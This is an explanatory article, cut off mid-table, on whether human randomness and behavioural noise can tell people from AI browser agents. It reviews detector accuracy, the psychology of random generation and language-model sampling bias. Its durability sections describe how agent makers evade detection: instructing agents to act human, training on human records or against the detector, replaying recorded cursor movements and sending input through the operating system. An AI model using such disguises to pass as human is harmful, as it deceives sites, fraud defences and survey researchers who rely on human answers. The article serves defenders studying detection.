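# Can human unpredictability tell people from AI agents, and for how long?

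## What would an unpredictability test have to show?

Bot detection means working out, from what a website can observe, whether a visitor is a person or a program. These programs, or bots, range from crawlers that index pages for search engines to scripts that try stolen passwords. Recently they have come to include AI agents, which are language models that operate software such as a web browser and carry out multi-step tasks on their own. One proposal for detecting agents relies on human unpredictability. People overshoot buttons, mistype and hesitate, and when they are asked for random numbers, the numbers they give are not very random. If agents do not vary in the same way, a website might be able to recognise them by watching their behaviour or by setting a short task.

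### Why websites want to know

By some counts, people are already a minority online. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the internet company Cloudflare attributed 57.5% of webpage requests to bots in June 2026, and that the French technology group Thales found bots had overtaken people in 2023. The two companies count differently, both sell security services, and nobody sees the whole web, so the exact share is uncertain.

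Advertisers pay for people to see their advertisements, and shops that count visits want to count customers. The reasons for telling agents from people in *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) include security, access control, traffic statistics, server capacity and new schemes that charge bots for the pages they fetch. MIT Media Lab's *How “personhood credentials” could help prove you’re a human online* is concerned with fraud and misinformation from accounts that only look human. Researchers who run surveys and psychology experiments perhaps have the plainest interest, because they pay for human answers and a form that a language model filled in is not evidence about people.

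A site may want to recognise agents without wanting to shut them out. *Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026) points out that shops, payment companies and search services now offer interfaces for agents, and proposes a test that admits agents but excludes simple scripts. Xu and Li reason that an agent uses computation on each request, much as a person uses attention, while a script can repeat a request with almost no computation.

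The easiest way to recognise an agent would be to have it identify itself, and Web Bot Auth lets operators do this by signing their bots' requests cryptographically. But signing is voluntary, as Wang and colleagues note, and an operator with bad intentions won't do it, so recognising that operator's agents has to rely on their behaviour.

### How an agent differs from a script

A scripted bot follows steps that its author fixed in advance, whereas an AI agent selects each step based on the current state of the page. Software sends that state to a language model as code, a screenshot or both. The model returns a command, such as a click or some text to type, a browser-control program executes it, and the cycle repeats. The agent can therefore handle unfamiliar pages. It also uses a real browser, sometimes on its user's own laptop, so its network address and browser details can look just like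 a customer's.

Detectors that know only people and scripts can stumble over this. Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, trained four kinds of classifier on human sessions and simulated bots, then gave them 1,025 sessions in which the language model Claude drove a browser. Three of the four took between 30% and 39% of the agent sessions for human. The remaining one caught them all, by way of such clues as missing scroll events. (Two of the six authors work at Kontext, a security company.)

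### Two meanings of "unpredictable"

The phrase "human unpredictability" can mean that people are more random than machines, or that they depart from randomness in ways an observer can recognise. Both claims can be true, but only the second can support a test.

The claim that people are simply more random than programs appears in popular explanations of CAPTCHAs, automated tests meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. According to Cloudflare's *How CAPTCHAs work*, people moving a cursor to the "I'm not a robot" box make "tiny unconscious movements that bots can't easily mimic", and a test can treat that randomness as a sign of a person.

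People who are asked to be random on purpose fall into systematic patterns that make their choices predictable, according to the consensus summarised in *A comparative evaluation of measures to assess randomness in human-generated sequences* (Angelike and Musch, 2024). *Explaining the flaws in human random generation as local sampling with momentum* (Castillo, León-Villagrá and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with the many tasks in which people vary their choices more than is good for them. For example, when options pay off at different rates, people spread their choices around instead of always taking the best one. In one of the paper's experiments, people asked to call out random human heights repeated the height they had just given in only 1.5% of steps, compared with 4.3% in shuffled versions of their own sequences.

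Entropy measures, in bits, how uncertain an observer is about the next item in a series. For options with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is the sum of −p log₂ p over all of them. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss, and a digit drawn evenly from ten has 3.32 bits, the most that ten options allow. The observer may also use earlier items, so a strict heads-tails-heads-tails series has zero entropy for anyone who saw the last toss, even though it has as many heads as tails. When people are asked to press two keys at random, the entropy is between 0 and 1 bit per press. A simple program by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, mentioned in *Inaccessible finely tuned RNG in humans*, guesses the next key correctly about 70% of the time, so each press carries at most about 0.88 bits.

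Suppose a website admits only visitors whose choices are random enough. A pseudo-random generator, the ordinary program behind dice in computer games, uses a fixed rule to stretch a short starting value into a long series. Nothing after the starting value is random, yet the series passes the usual statistical tests. Cryptographers design their generators to a stricter standard, under which someone who has seen all the output so far should have no practical way to guess the next bit noticeably better than chance. Andrew Yao proved in 1982 that a generator that meets this standard also passes every other efficient statistical test. Practically any program can call such a generator, so the website would admit programs and turn people away.

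A good score also doesn't show where a series came from. Bassham, Rukhin and colleagues (2010) published tests of this kind for the US standards institute NIST in *A Statistical Test Suite for Random and Pseudorandom Number Generators*, and warned that no set of them can certify a generator as fit for a particular use. People judging by eye do no better. In a passage reproduced in *Detecting visual texture patterns in binary sequences through pattern features*, the computer scientist Donald Knuth remarked that most people would look at a table of truly random digits and deny that it was random.

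Language models are very bad at making random choices without a random number generator. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), researchers asked a model 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 10, and it answered 7 in 97% of cases. Its answers had under 0.3 bits of entropy each, out of a possible 3.32. A randomness test would catch this model, but an agent that can run code could remove the defect with one line that picks the number for it.

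A usable test has to look for the particular way in which people fail to be random, or the particular shape of their noise. For cursor movement, it has to check whether the jitter resembles that of a hand, because a program can easily add random jitter to a straight path. Even such a test is not guaranteed to work. Once psychologists have published that people repeat themselves too rarely, a programmer can write a generator that does the same.

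### Where people have looked for the pattern

The most direct test is to ask the visitor to make up random digits or coin flips. *Humans can consciously generate random number sequences* (Persaud, 2005) proposed this as a possible test for artificial intelligence. In *A cognitive fingerprint in human random number generation*, Schulz, Baier and colleagues (2021) collected digits from 115 people and could usually tell, from 300 digits, whether two series came from the same person. Telling individuals apart in this way does not yet show that such sequences can distinguish people from software.

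Other researchers study the small variations in how someone moves a mouse, scrolls or types. People produce these variations without being asked, and a site can record them while the visitor does something else. Wang and colleagues compared seven agents with 56 students on a dummy website and found, among other oddities, that some agents pasted whole texts at once and some had cursors that jumped straight to their target.

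The remaining place to look is in how someone does a task, such as which mistakes they make, in what order they click, and what they do after losing a round. Psychologists have measured such things for decades. *Process Matters More Than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (Rmus, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) calls them process features and compares people with agents on 30 short tasks. Three of the four authors work at Proof of Human, a company that develops human verification, so they have a commercial interest in the answer.

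### How good is good enough?

A detector is a program that scores a session as human or automated. The site acts when the score reaches a chosen threshold. A stricter threshold catches more agents but also produces more false positives, people the detector wrongly marks as automated.

Because the threshold is a choice, researchers often report the AUC ("area under the curve"), which does not depend on it. The AUC is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen human session as more human than a randomly chosen automated one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. On the tasks where agents and people did equally well, Rmus and colleagues got an average AUC of 0.55 from the results alone and 0.88 from process features.

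The catch rate alone doesn't show whether a detector can tell agents from people. A single-feature detector built by Choudhary and colleagues caught every agent, but only by labelling every visitor an agent, people included. Its AUC was 0.5, no better than chance.

When agents are rare, even an accurate detector can flag more people than agents. Suppose a site has 10,000 visitors, of whom 100 (1%) are agents. A detector that catches 95% of agents and wrongly flags 5% of people would flag 95 agents and 495 people. Only about 16% of the 590 flagged visitors would be agents.

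This detector would be a strong result in a research paper. If the scores of people and agents form bell curves of equal width, its error rates correspond to an AUC of 0.99. Under the same assumption, a single task with an AUC of 0.88 would have to flag about half of all people to catch 95% of agents, though several tasks together could do better. If 1% of those tested were agents, the detector would have to wrongly flag fewer than one person in a hundred for even half of its flags to be right. Deployed systems may fall far short of that. Osmonbekov cites a University of Bamberg study in which detection systems wrongly obstructed 7% to 15% of real traffic.

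The share of agents matters as much as the detector. In MediaPost's *Human Traffic Slows, Automation Grows 8 Times Faster*, an executive of the bot-detection company HUMAN Security puts agents at about 2% of the traffic it observed. At 2%, with everyone else human, 28% of the flags in the example would be right. Some pages are at the other extreme. Ullrich (2026), in *Why we use CAPTCHAs*, put one of these tests on several pages of a security institute's website, and only one request in about 300 passed. Where nearly every visitor is a bot, nearly every flag is correct, and a mediocre detector will do. (Ullrich's figure does count every failure as a bot, though he also found that people had failed on the login page by pressing the button before the check was finished.)

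### What "durable" asks for

All these error rates belong to a particular opponent. A signal is durable if it still separates people from agents after the agents' makers know of it and try to remove it, and they can try more or less hard:

1. They can leave the agent as sold, with no attempt at disguise.
2. They can tell it to act human, in its instructions or through a few hand-written rules for pauses and curved cursor paths.
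3. They can train it on records of what people did.
4. They can train it against the detector itself, with the detector's verdicts, or the features behind those verdicts, as the target.

A good result against an agent as sold is very weak evidence about the rest of the list. Roundtable, the company behind Proof of Human, concedes in *CAPTCHAs can still detect AI agents* that its own result establishes a gap only for current attackers. On three decision tasks, its classifier mistook at most 20% of runs by three leading 2025 models for human. The share was 44% for Centaur, a model that other researchers had trained on 10.7 million human decisions. When Rmus and colleagues trained models to match the features the classifier measured, the share rose to 66% on average and 90.5% for the most successful model. Even this was not the hardest case, because the models were trained to match human averages,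 without feedback from the classifier.

The result also depends on what the attacker is allowed to control. Choudhary and colleagues tried five degrees of disguise, from none to the replay of recorded human cursor movements, and their detector caught all 2,299 sessions. However, the attacker had to work through Playwright, a common browser-control program that does not produce the stream of raw events that a physical mouse does. The researchers say this difference is how the detector caught the agents, and that they did not test attackers who send input through the operating system. The perfect score therefore comes from a quirk of one tool, which somebody could fix without making the agent behave any more like a person.

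Agrawal, in *Proof of Human as a research agenda, not a product feature*, would judge durability by how much it costs to forge human behaviour across millions of sessions, against a defender who keeps changing the test. Agrawal is a founder of the company, but the point is fair. The answer then depends on how much the attacker stands to gain. A forgery that costs ten cents a session would make it unprofitable to fill in surveys for five cents each, but it would not deter a thief who needs to get into one bank account.

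## How random are people when they try to be?

Psychologists measure how random people can be with the random generation task. The experimenter explains chance to the participants, often using the example of a coin or of numbered balls that go back into their box after each draw. The participants then produce, without feedback, a long series of heads and tails, digits or letters, as if chance had picked each item. The experimenter compares their series with what chance would produce.

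The philosopher Hans Reichenbach claimed in 1949 that people could not be random, however hard they tried. Wagenaar (1972), in *Generation of Random Sequences by Human Subjects*, reviewed 15 experiments relevant to this claim. All but one of the experimenters found systematic departures from randomness, and most found that people switch between options too often. The exception, Ross, asked people to stamp an X or an O on cards. Wagenaar suspected that bored participants kept using the stamp they were holding, and that this cancelled out the usual tendency to switch.

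Wagenaar could conclude little beyond that, because the experiments were so different. The number of options ranged from 2 to 26, the sequence length from 20 to 2,520 items, the number of participants from 2 to 124, and the pace from one item every four seconds to four a second. Some participants called out their choices, while others wrote them down and could look back at them. No two experiments differed in only one of these ways, so when results conflicted, as they did over whether hurrying makes people more or less random, there was no way to tell why.

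The experimenters had also counted different things. Someone who recites the alphabet over and over uses every letter equally often, so the sequence looks perfectly random if you count single letters, but not at all random if you count pairs. Wagenaar accepted that people deviate from randomness, but left open how far and why.

### The usual mistakes

Here is an invented series of 25 digits from 0 to 9, with most of the usual mistakes in it:

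7 2 9 4 1 8 3 5 6 2 7 4 3 9 8 7 1 5 4 2 6 5 0 3 2

People who try to produce random digits tend to avoid using the same digit twice in a row. Grigoriev (2024), in *Indicators of the human origin of numbers*, cites a study by Boland and Hutchinson in which 70% of people produced 25 digits without a single such repeat. In a random series, each digit after the first has a one-in-ten chance of matching the one before it, so 25 digits contain 2.4 repeats on average, and only 8% of series contain none.

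The first nine digits of the invented series are all different, which would happen by chance about once in 275 tries. People tend to use every option before repeating one, a habit that Grigoriev calls cyclicity. They also restore balance too soon. The invented series has 13 digits from the lower half (0 to 4) and 12 from the upper half. A random series of this length splits that evenly 31% of the time, but 49% of Boland and Hutchinson's students produced one that did.

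Seven of the 24 steps go to a neighbouring digit, as in 5 6 or 9 8, compared with about four expected by chance. People slip into counting, and the psychologist Alphonse Chapanis found in 1953 that they count down (9 8 7) more often than up (4 5 6). Perhaps counting up is such an obvious pattern that people notice themselves doing it and stop.

The zero appears once, near the end. People neglect zero and generally prefer small digits to large ones, though 7 is a favourite when they have to name just one. This is a little odd given their preference for balance. They seem to keep the series looking balanced from moment to moment without accurately counting how often they use each digit.

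Much of the research uses only two options, where people's main mistake is alternating too often. The alternation rate is the share of steps at which the choice changes, and for a fair coin it is 0.5 on average. If we replace every digit in the invented series with "low" or "high", the choice changes at 15 of the 24 steps, a rate of 0.625. Falk and Konold (1997), in *Making Sense of Randomness*, collected average rates between 0.56 and 0.63 from earlier experiments. At a rate of 0.6, an observer who always bets on a change wins 60% of the time. Each choice still carries 0.97 bits of entropy out of a possible 1, so the sequences are not very far from random by this measure.

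These rates vary between experiments. For *The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?* (2017), Kleinberg, Liang and Mullainathan recruited 638 people online to imitate a coin in strings of eight flips, and told them they would be paid only if a program could not confidently identify their flips as human. Their alternation rate was 0.527. After three tails in a row, they chose heads 52% of the time, compared with 70% in older data that the paper uses for comparison. The two experiments differed in more than payment, so payment may not explain the change.

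Some patterns did survive. After tails, heads, tails, people continued the alternation 60% of the time, and 57% of all strings began with heads.

All of these figures leave out 167 of the 638 participants, whom Kleinberg and colleagues removed for giving the same string in more than five rounds. Removing them makes sense in a study of how well people imitate a coin, but a website that set such a task would have to deal with them. Falk and Konold also note that a minority usually switches too rarely rather than too often, which the averages hide.

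### Why people make them

One explanation is that people misunderstand chance. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued that people judge sequences by representativeness, which *Generating randomness* summarises as expecting short sequences to have the properties of long ones. A fair coin gives close to half heads in a thousand tosses, so people expect close to half in six, and after several heads they feel that tails is due (the gambler's fallacy). Someone who produces a sequence this way corrects each imbalance as soon as it appears, and so switches too often.

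Falk and Konold explain the mistaken idea differently. They suggest that people look for a short description of a sequence, such as "eight heads" or "heads and tails in turn", and call the sequence random when they can't find one. In three experiments, measures of how hard a sequence is to encode predicted people's ratings of its randomness better than its actual randomness did. In an earlier study by Falk, people gave the highest randomness ratings to 21-symbol sequences with an alternation rate of 0.6, although entropy is highest at 0.5.

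Rating experiments are useful because people judge sequences without having to produce them. If raters also prefer sequences that switch too often, then tiredness or poor memory for one's own choices can't fully explain the bias. Wagenaar had asked for more experiments of this kind. He knew of five. In three, people could not pick out the truly random series, and in two they could, but he did not consider one of those two decisive because it had used series that were too plainly non-random.

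A correct idea of chance is not enough to produce a random sequence. *How to estimate the randomness in random sequence generation tasks?* (Barbasz, Stettner and colleagues, 2008) cites a study in which professional statisticians also failed to do so.

The idea may also be less mistaken than it looks. People only ever see short stretches of chance events, in which some patterns are less likely to appear than others of the same length. Of the 32 possible results of five coin tosses, four contain three heads followed by a tail, but only three contain four heads in a row, because the sequence of five heads contains that run twice. Someone who notices only whether a pattern turned up would be right to find the long run rarer. In *A Re-Examination of “Bias” in Human Randomness Perception*, people first watched a random source and then produced sequences of their own. By measures suited to such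 limited experience, their sequences closely resembled truly random ones. The sample was small, and the researchers concede that the participants may have been mimicking what they had just seen.

Other explanations concern memory, but they differ on whether people have too little or too much of it. Yaakov Kareev thinks people try to balance the options over the few items they can remember. This fits the arithmetic rather well, since three heads and three tails in random order change sides at 60% of the steps on average, while ten of each change at only 53%. Robert Weiss held that people need some distraction from their earlier choices to be random, since they can avoid repeating only what they remember. Falk and Konold reconcile the two by attributing the problem to a memory of middling length. Someone with unlimited memory could keep every count correct, and someone with none would start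 afresh at each step, as independence requires.

The evidence on memory is mixed too. Towse and Valentine (1997), in *Random generation of numbers*, found that people who remembered their own choices better also produced more random series. People's series were less random when they had more numbers to choose from, but memory did not explain that effect. But Falk and Konold cite experiments by Wagenaar in which distraction and a heavier memory load made people more random.

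Producing a random series also depends on inhibition, the ability to suppress a habitual response. In models that Barbasz and colleagues describe, one mental process proposes the next item and another checks whether the series still looks random enough. Counting comes easily, so the checking process has to keep rejecting it. When that process is impaired, people should count more, and patients with Alzheimer's disease do count more in this task the more severe their dementia is.

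Boredom might have a similar effect in long series, but here the theories become hard to test. Weiss held that people need both to attend to being random and to be distracted from what they have just said. As Wagenaar complained, this can explain any result, since worse performance can always be blamed on too little attention or too little distraction.

Castillo and colleagues offer a more recent explanation, local sampling, in which the mind moves from one option to another nearby and tends to keep going in the same direction. This would produce runs of neighbouring digits even if people had no mistaken beliefs about chance. Computer models of this kind reproduced the data better than the alternatives, and the researchers connect the flaws in people's sequences to the ordinary noise in their behaviour in other tasks.

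Which explanation is right matters for a test of whether someone is human, because it affects how easily people could lose these flaws. Teaching can correct a mistaken idea of randomness, and a written list can make up for a poor memory. Flaws that come from how the mind produces options may be much harder to get rid of.

### Guessing the next choice

In the 1950s, David Hagelbarger at Bell Labs built a machine that exploited these habits to play matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if both choose the same side of a coin and the other wins if they differ. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, then built a simpler machine.

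Shannon's machine distinguished eight situations, based on whether the player had won or lost each of the last two rounds and whether the player had switched choices between them. For each situation, it stored what the player had done next. If the player had reacted the same way the last two times, the machine bet on that reaction again. Otherwise it chose at random. Both machines won more than half of their rounds against people. A player who chose at random would have broken even in the long run.

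There is more to predict with digits. In *Analysing Humanly Generated Random Number Sequences*, Schulz, Schmalbach and colleagues (2012) asked 20 students to name digits from 1 to 9 in time with a tone that sounded every second. Each student produced two series of 300 digits, with seven minutes of rest in between. The researchers used one series to predict the other. At each point, their program took the last few digits, tried each of the nine possible next digits, and chose the one that made the pattern most common in the student's other series. The program also counted near matches, weighted by how many digits would have to be inserted, deleted, replaced or swapped to make them exact.

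Random guessing would be right 11% of the time. Always guessing a student's favourite digit was right 14% of the time, and a program that used the previous seven digits was right 27% of the time. The program's accuracy ranged from little better than the 14% from the favourite-digit rule, for the least predictable students, to about 45% for the most predictable. Predictions based on another student's series were less accurate, but they also improved when the program looked further back. So the students apparently shared some habits, such as avoiding repeats, and had others of their own.

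Coin flips are harder to predict. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) used the online coin-flip data to estimate how well any rule could guess the eighth flip from the first seven. The researchers had about 164 strings for each of the 128 possible openings, so they could make a table of how often people followed each opening with heads. With that much data, no other rule that uses only the first seven flips should do much better than the table.

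Each prediction's score is the square of its error, so lower is better. If a rule gives heads a probability of 0.6 and heads comes up, the error is 0.4 and the score is 0.16. Always predicting 0.5 scores 0.25. The table scored 0.2441. Two established models of the gambler's fallacy scored 0.2494 and 0.2492, achieving only 10% and 14% of the table's improvement over 0.25. A rule based only on the number of earlier heads achieved 59%.

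The possible improvement is itself small. At a score of 0.2441, someone who always bet on the likelier side would win at most about 58% of the time. Telling a single string of eight flips made up by a person from eight real coin flips is about as hard. Kleinberg and colleagues' best score on that task corresponds to at most 59% correct answers, compared with 50% for guessing.

*Inaccessible finely tuned RNG in humans* reports that Aaronson's program correctly guesses which of two keys a person will press next about 70% of the time. This is compatible with the table because the program adapts to one person over many presses, whereas the table pools seven flips from each of hundreds of people. Much of what makes people predictable seems to be individual, and an observer needs a fairly long series to learn it.

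### Can people do it after all?

In a 2005 paper proposing random numbers as a test for artificial intelligence, Persaud reported that the numbers healthy adults dictated were evenly spread, independent of one another and unpredictable. Persaud argued that an artificial intelligence that works as the brain does should be able to do the same. The test therefore looks for randomness, which programs can easily produce, rather than for human flaws.

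Figurska, Stańczyk and Kulesza soon responded by repeating the experiment with more careful laboratory procedure. They stated their conclusion in the title of their paper, *Humans cannot consciously generate random numbers sequences* (2007).

Bains (2008), in *Random number generation and creativity*, also repeated Persaud's experiment, with more participants, who were highly numerate and called out digits from 0 to 9. They produced too many neighbouring pairs and too few repeats, as earlier research would predict. Bains then tried to weaken their concentration by having them use a foreign language and by giving them alcohol, but neither changed how random their answers were. This counts against the view that random generation takes great mental effort, and Bains concluded that it is a basic function of the mind, even if the results are not mathematically random.

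Bains and Figurska's group have the stronger case, since their results agree with decades of other experiments. Persaud's result is still understandable, because whether a series passes depends on which tests the researcher applies and how long the series is. For example, in Thomas's (2009) undergraduate thesis, *Human Random Capacities Through Repeated Numeric Sampling*, most of the human series passed a test of whether all digits appeared about equally often, while half of the series from dice rolls failed it. More of the human series failed as the tests became stricter.

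### Practice and opponents

There is better evidence that people can become more random. In *Can People Behave "Randomly?"* (1986), Allen Neuringer had students produce long sequences by pressing two keys. Without feedback, their sequences differed clearly from those of a computer's random number generator. Neuringer then gave them regular feedback on several statistics of their sequences, and they practised until those statistics no longer distinguished them from the generator. The students had learned to pass the particular tests they were shown, and another test might still have told their sequences from the generator's. But practice did remove the ordinary signs of human choice, which those tests included.

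Doing the same with ten digits may be harder. *Characterizing human random-sequence generation in competitive and non-competitive environments* (Wong, Merholz and Maoz, 2021) mentions a study in which long training made successive digits more independent of each other. The experimenter was the only participant, and some digits still appeared more often than others.

An opponent can partly replace a trainer in teaching people to be random, because a player with a visible pattern loses. Wong and colleagues had students press keys for rock, paper or scissors 200 times as randomly as they could, then play 200 rounds against a computer, then repeat the first task. The computer searched each student's earlier moves and results for patterns and played against them. Some students knew this and were told they had to be random to win, while others were told only to try to win.

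The researchers measured randomness with a compression program, which replaces recurring patterns with short codes and so shrinks a repetitive series more than a random one. They divided each student's score by the average score of 1,000 pseudo-random series of the same length, so a typical pseudo-random series scores 1. During the game, the students' scores were statistically indistinguishable from those of the pseudo-random series. The students who knew how the computer played did no better than the others.

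The comparison uses a single measure and covers 99 students, after the researchers excluded 12 whose series had outlying scores. The result is still striking, given that people supposedly can't be random. But the students did not keep up the improvement when they were asked after the game to produce another random series, with nobody to beat.

Kim, Ohara and Kurokawa (2026), in *Toward an Origin of Human Randomness*, asked whether a human opponent has such an effect. Nine people played rock-paper-scissors in all 36 pairings, with three matches of 300 rounds per pairing, which gave 216 series of moves. The researchers used a related measure of complexity, the number of different phrases a program needs to build a series. When people played against a random computer opponent, the highest count was 84.

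Against human opponents, 14 series reached 84 and six exceeded it, with a maximum of 86. The rest stayed below 84. This is weak evidence that human opponents had an effect, since the highest value in a set depends partly on how many series it contains, and Kim and colleagues do not claim a general rise.

They also found that within matches, when a player used the move that beats the opponent's recent favourite, the opponent's next few moves tended to be slightly more varied. To check whether this came from the interaction, the researchers shifted one player's series in time, so that the moves no longer answered each other. Over all rounds, the increase in variety was not reliably larger in the real matches than in the shifted ones, but it was when the opponent had been clearly favouring some move. So a human opponent may disturb a habit that has become obvious, but the study doesn't prove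 cause and effect or show that playing people makes a person random.

These results are a problem for any test that assumes a fixed human pattern. A website that asks for random digits without giving feedback would probably get the familiar mistakes, because psychologists found them under those conditions and Wong's students returned to their habits as soon as the game ended. But the strength of the pattern depends on the number of options, the reward and what the visitor thinks the task is about. A site that turned its test into a game, or showed people a randomness score to keep them interested, could train them out of the mistakes the test was meant to detect.

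Asking visitors to be as random as possible also creates a problem, because those who are good at it would look more like a program than those who barely try. The site would need comparison data from people who did exactly the same task under the same conditions. Even then, it would have to decide how to treat people who switch too rarely and people who type the same eight flips every time.

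## How random are language models, and do they err like people?

A language model normally uses a random number generator for every word it writes. It produces text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or short strings of digits. At each step, the model computes a score for every possible next token, and software converts the scores into probabilities. A program called a sampler then draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text.

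A model could therefore be far more random than people. If it gave each of the ten digits a probability of 10%, the sampler would produce digits as random as any program's. But if the model gives 7 a probability of 97%, the sampler draws 7 almost every time. So when a model's numbers aren't random, the cause is the probabilities it assigns, not the sampler.

Users can adjust the draw with a setting called temperature. The software divides every score by the temperature T before converting it, so a token whose score is higher than another's by d becomes e^(d/T) times as likely. A high temperature brings the probabilities closer together, but often not by enough. In some tasks in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, the scores of the two most likely tokens were more than 14 apart. At the usual temperature of 1, that gap makes one token over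 a million times as likely as the other. A 70/30 split between them would require a temperature of about 17, but the model's provider allows at most 2.

The results also depend on how someone asks. A user can request one number per conversation, so that the model has no access to its earlier answers, or a thousand numbers in one answer, so that each number depends on those before it. The model can also write and run a program that generates the numbers. A model that fails badly in separate conversations may do passably in one long answer and perfectly with a program.

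### One number at a time

Most researchers ask a model for a number about a hundred times and count the answers. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, instead calculated the probabilities directly for 18 lines of open-weight (downloadable) models. The prompt asked for a random whole number from 1 to N, with N set to 5, 10, 20, 30 or 100. For each number, Ansari multiplied the probabilities of its tokens by the probability that the model stops after them. Without the stopping probability, the result for 1 would include cases in which the model goes on to write 17.

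Ansari used the total variation distance to measure how far the results were from an even choice. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities of any event under two distributions, and it is 0 when the distributions are identical. With 30 numbers to choose from, the largest possible distance is 0.967, which a model reaches by always giving the same number.

The main comparison was between base models, which have had only their first training on text, and instruction-tuned models, which are the same models further trained to follow requests. In all 15 pairs that gave usable answers, the tuned model was further from an even choice. For numbers from 1 to 30, the median distance was about 0.2 for base models and 0.74 for tuned ones. The smallest increase was from 0.145 to 0.260. The largest was in Google's Gemma-3-4b, from 0.135 to 0.966, and its tuned version answered 17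 with a probability of 99.96%.

Tuned models almost never chose the ends of a range from 1 to N. They chose 1 and N less than 0.001 times as often as an average number in between, compared with 0.3 to 0.6 times for base models. Tuned models also avoided round numbers. When the range went up to 100, they almost never chose multiples of ten, while base models chose them 92% as often as expected from uniform random choice.

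The favourite numbers were less consistent. In the range 1 to 10, the favourite was 7 in 28 of the 33 combinations of tuned model and prompt format. In the range 1 to 100, the most common favourite was 42, but it came first in only 13 of the 33. Tuning made 17 more likely in ten pairs and less likely in five, so it seems to make a model settle on some number without determining which.

Ansari compares these results with a 1976 study in which the psychologists Michael Kubovy and Joseph Psotka asked 558 passers-by for the first number that came to mind between 0 and 9. Across this study and three earlier ones, 28.4% of 1,770 people chose 7. Kubovy and Psotka thought that people try to give an answer that looks spontaneous. They conjectured that 7 looks spontaneous because it is not an endpoint, a midpoint, an even number or a multiple of 3.

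Tuned models fit part of this account. They favour 7, they avoid endpoints, and most of them favour odd numbers when the range goes up to 100. But they do not consistently avoid midpoints. When the choice was from 1 to 5, the midpoint 3 was nearly always the most common answer. The account also does not include the models' avoidance of round numbers, but Kubovy and Psotka could hardly have found such a habit, because the ranges they asked about (0 to 9, 20 to 29 and 70 to 79) contain no multiple of ten except at the lower end.

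People and tuned models differ much more in how strongly they prefer their favourites. The excess of 7s alone means that people's answers are at least 0.18 away from an even choice. When models chose a number from 1 to 10, the median distance was 0.19 for base models and 0.74 for tuned ones. A crowd of people who each give one number may therefore look more like a base model than a tuned one, which is a problem for using tuned models as stand-ins for people.

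None of Ansari's models has more than 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the leading models are far larger. Their makers don't reveal the full probabilities, so researchers have to estimate them by counting answers. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, does this for several of Google's Gemini models, among others. In one test, the prompt told the model to choose which of four servers to inspect for intruders, picking each equally often so that an attacker could not exploit a pattern. An attacker who always targeted the least-inspected server would succeed 75% of the time if the choices were even, but succeeded between 96.6% and 99.9% of the time against the three Gemini models, over 1,024 separate calls each.

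Other tests by Gu and colleagues show how much a model's choice can depend on irrelevant details, such as the order of the options. When they offered a model the options "left", "right", "up", "down" and "fire", it tended to choose "up". When they moved "up" and "down" to the front of the list, it tended to choose "left" and "right".

In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 15 distributions, from a biased coin to bell curves and more unusual shapes. They made 1,000 separate calls for each distribution and applied a statistical test that a proper generator would pass 99% of the time. Ten models failed on every distribution, and the other passed only on the biased coin. The same problem appeared in more ordinary tasks. When asked to describe people in coats, with seven colours appearing equally often,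 Llama 3.3 made 96% of the coats green.

*UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) used a more lenient test on 448 tasks, including word problems and short programs whose random output the model had to imitate. Each model answered a task in 100 separate calls and failed only if its answers fit the right distribution so poorly that a correct sampler would do as badly less than once in 10,000 tries. Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Super passed 33% of the tasks, GPT-5.4 passed 15% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 5%. The small Qwen3.5-2B passed 18%, so larger models did not reliably do better.

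Noticing the problem takes a fair number of answers. With five answers per task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 95% of tasks, and with 20 it still passed 34%. A single answer is usually plausible, so a website that asked one visitor for one random number would learn very little from it, even if the same model gave every website that number.

### Why tuning makes it worse

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* traces the change through the training of OLMo-2, whose developers have published every stage. The average distance from the requested distribution was 0.236 for the base model and rose to 0.321, 0.411 and 0.442 after the three later stages. Further training alone does not seem to explain the rise, because a version of Qwen2.5 with extensive extra training on code was no worse than its base model, while the instruction-tuned version was much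 worse.

*Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) describes a feature of this kind of training that may explain why the fault goes uncorrected. Developers usually score each answer separately, but randomness is a property of many answers together. If someone asks for a number from 1 to 10, 7 is a good answer, and scoring it alone doesn't reveal that the model gives it every time.

Abaskohi and colleagues' detailed results show that tuning lowered the scores of two of the three small models they tested before and after it, although they write that it slightly improved the scores. Qwen3.5-2B passed 16.6% of the text and code tasks before tuning and 13.3% afterwards, and Llama-3.2-1B also got worse. Tuning did help in one way, because tuned models less often gave impossible values, such as a number outside the range.

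### Many numbers in one answer

Models do better when they produce all their numbers in one answer. Each new number can then depend on the earlier ones, so the model can correct for values it has used too little. When Zhao and colleagues requested batches of 1,000 numbers, the median model passed for one of the 15 distributions (7%) and the best passed for six.

People do this too, with the same drawback. The tests that Zhao and colleagues used count how often each value appears and ignore the order, so a model that kept repeating the digits from 0 to 9 in the same order would pass them. Gu and colleagues found batches in which the values repeated every ten numbers. They also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for one digit at a time while showing it all its earlier answers. The digits came out fairly evenly, but the model tended to avoid those it had used in the last few steps.

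*A Comparison of Large Language Model and Human Performance* (Harrison, 2024) compared 10,000 series of digits from GPT-3.5 with series from the 37 people in the experiment by Figurska, Stańczyk and Kulesza. The table gives the share of steps at which each pattern occurred.

| Step | Chance | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same digit again | 10% | 7.6% | 0.1% |
| One higher | 9% | 15.4% | 6.3% |
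| One lower | 9% | 16.9% | 7.8% |

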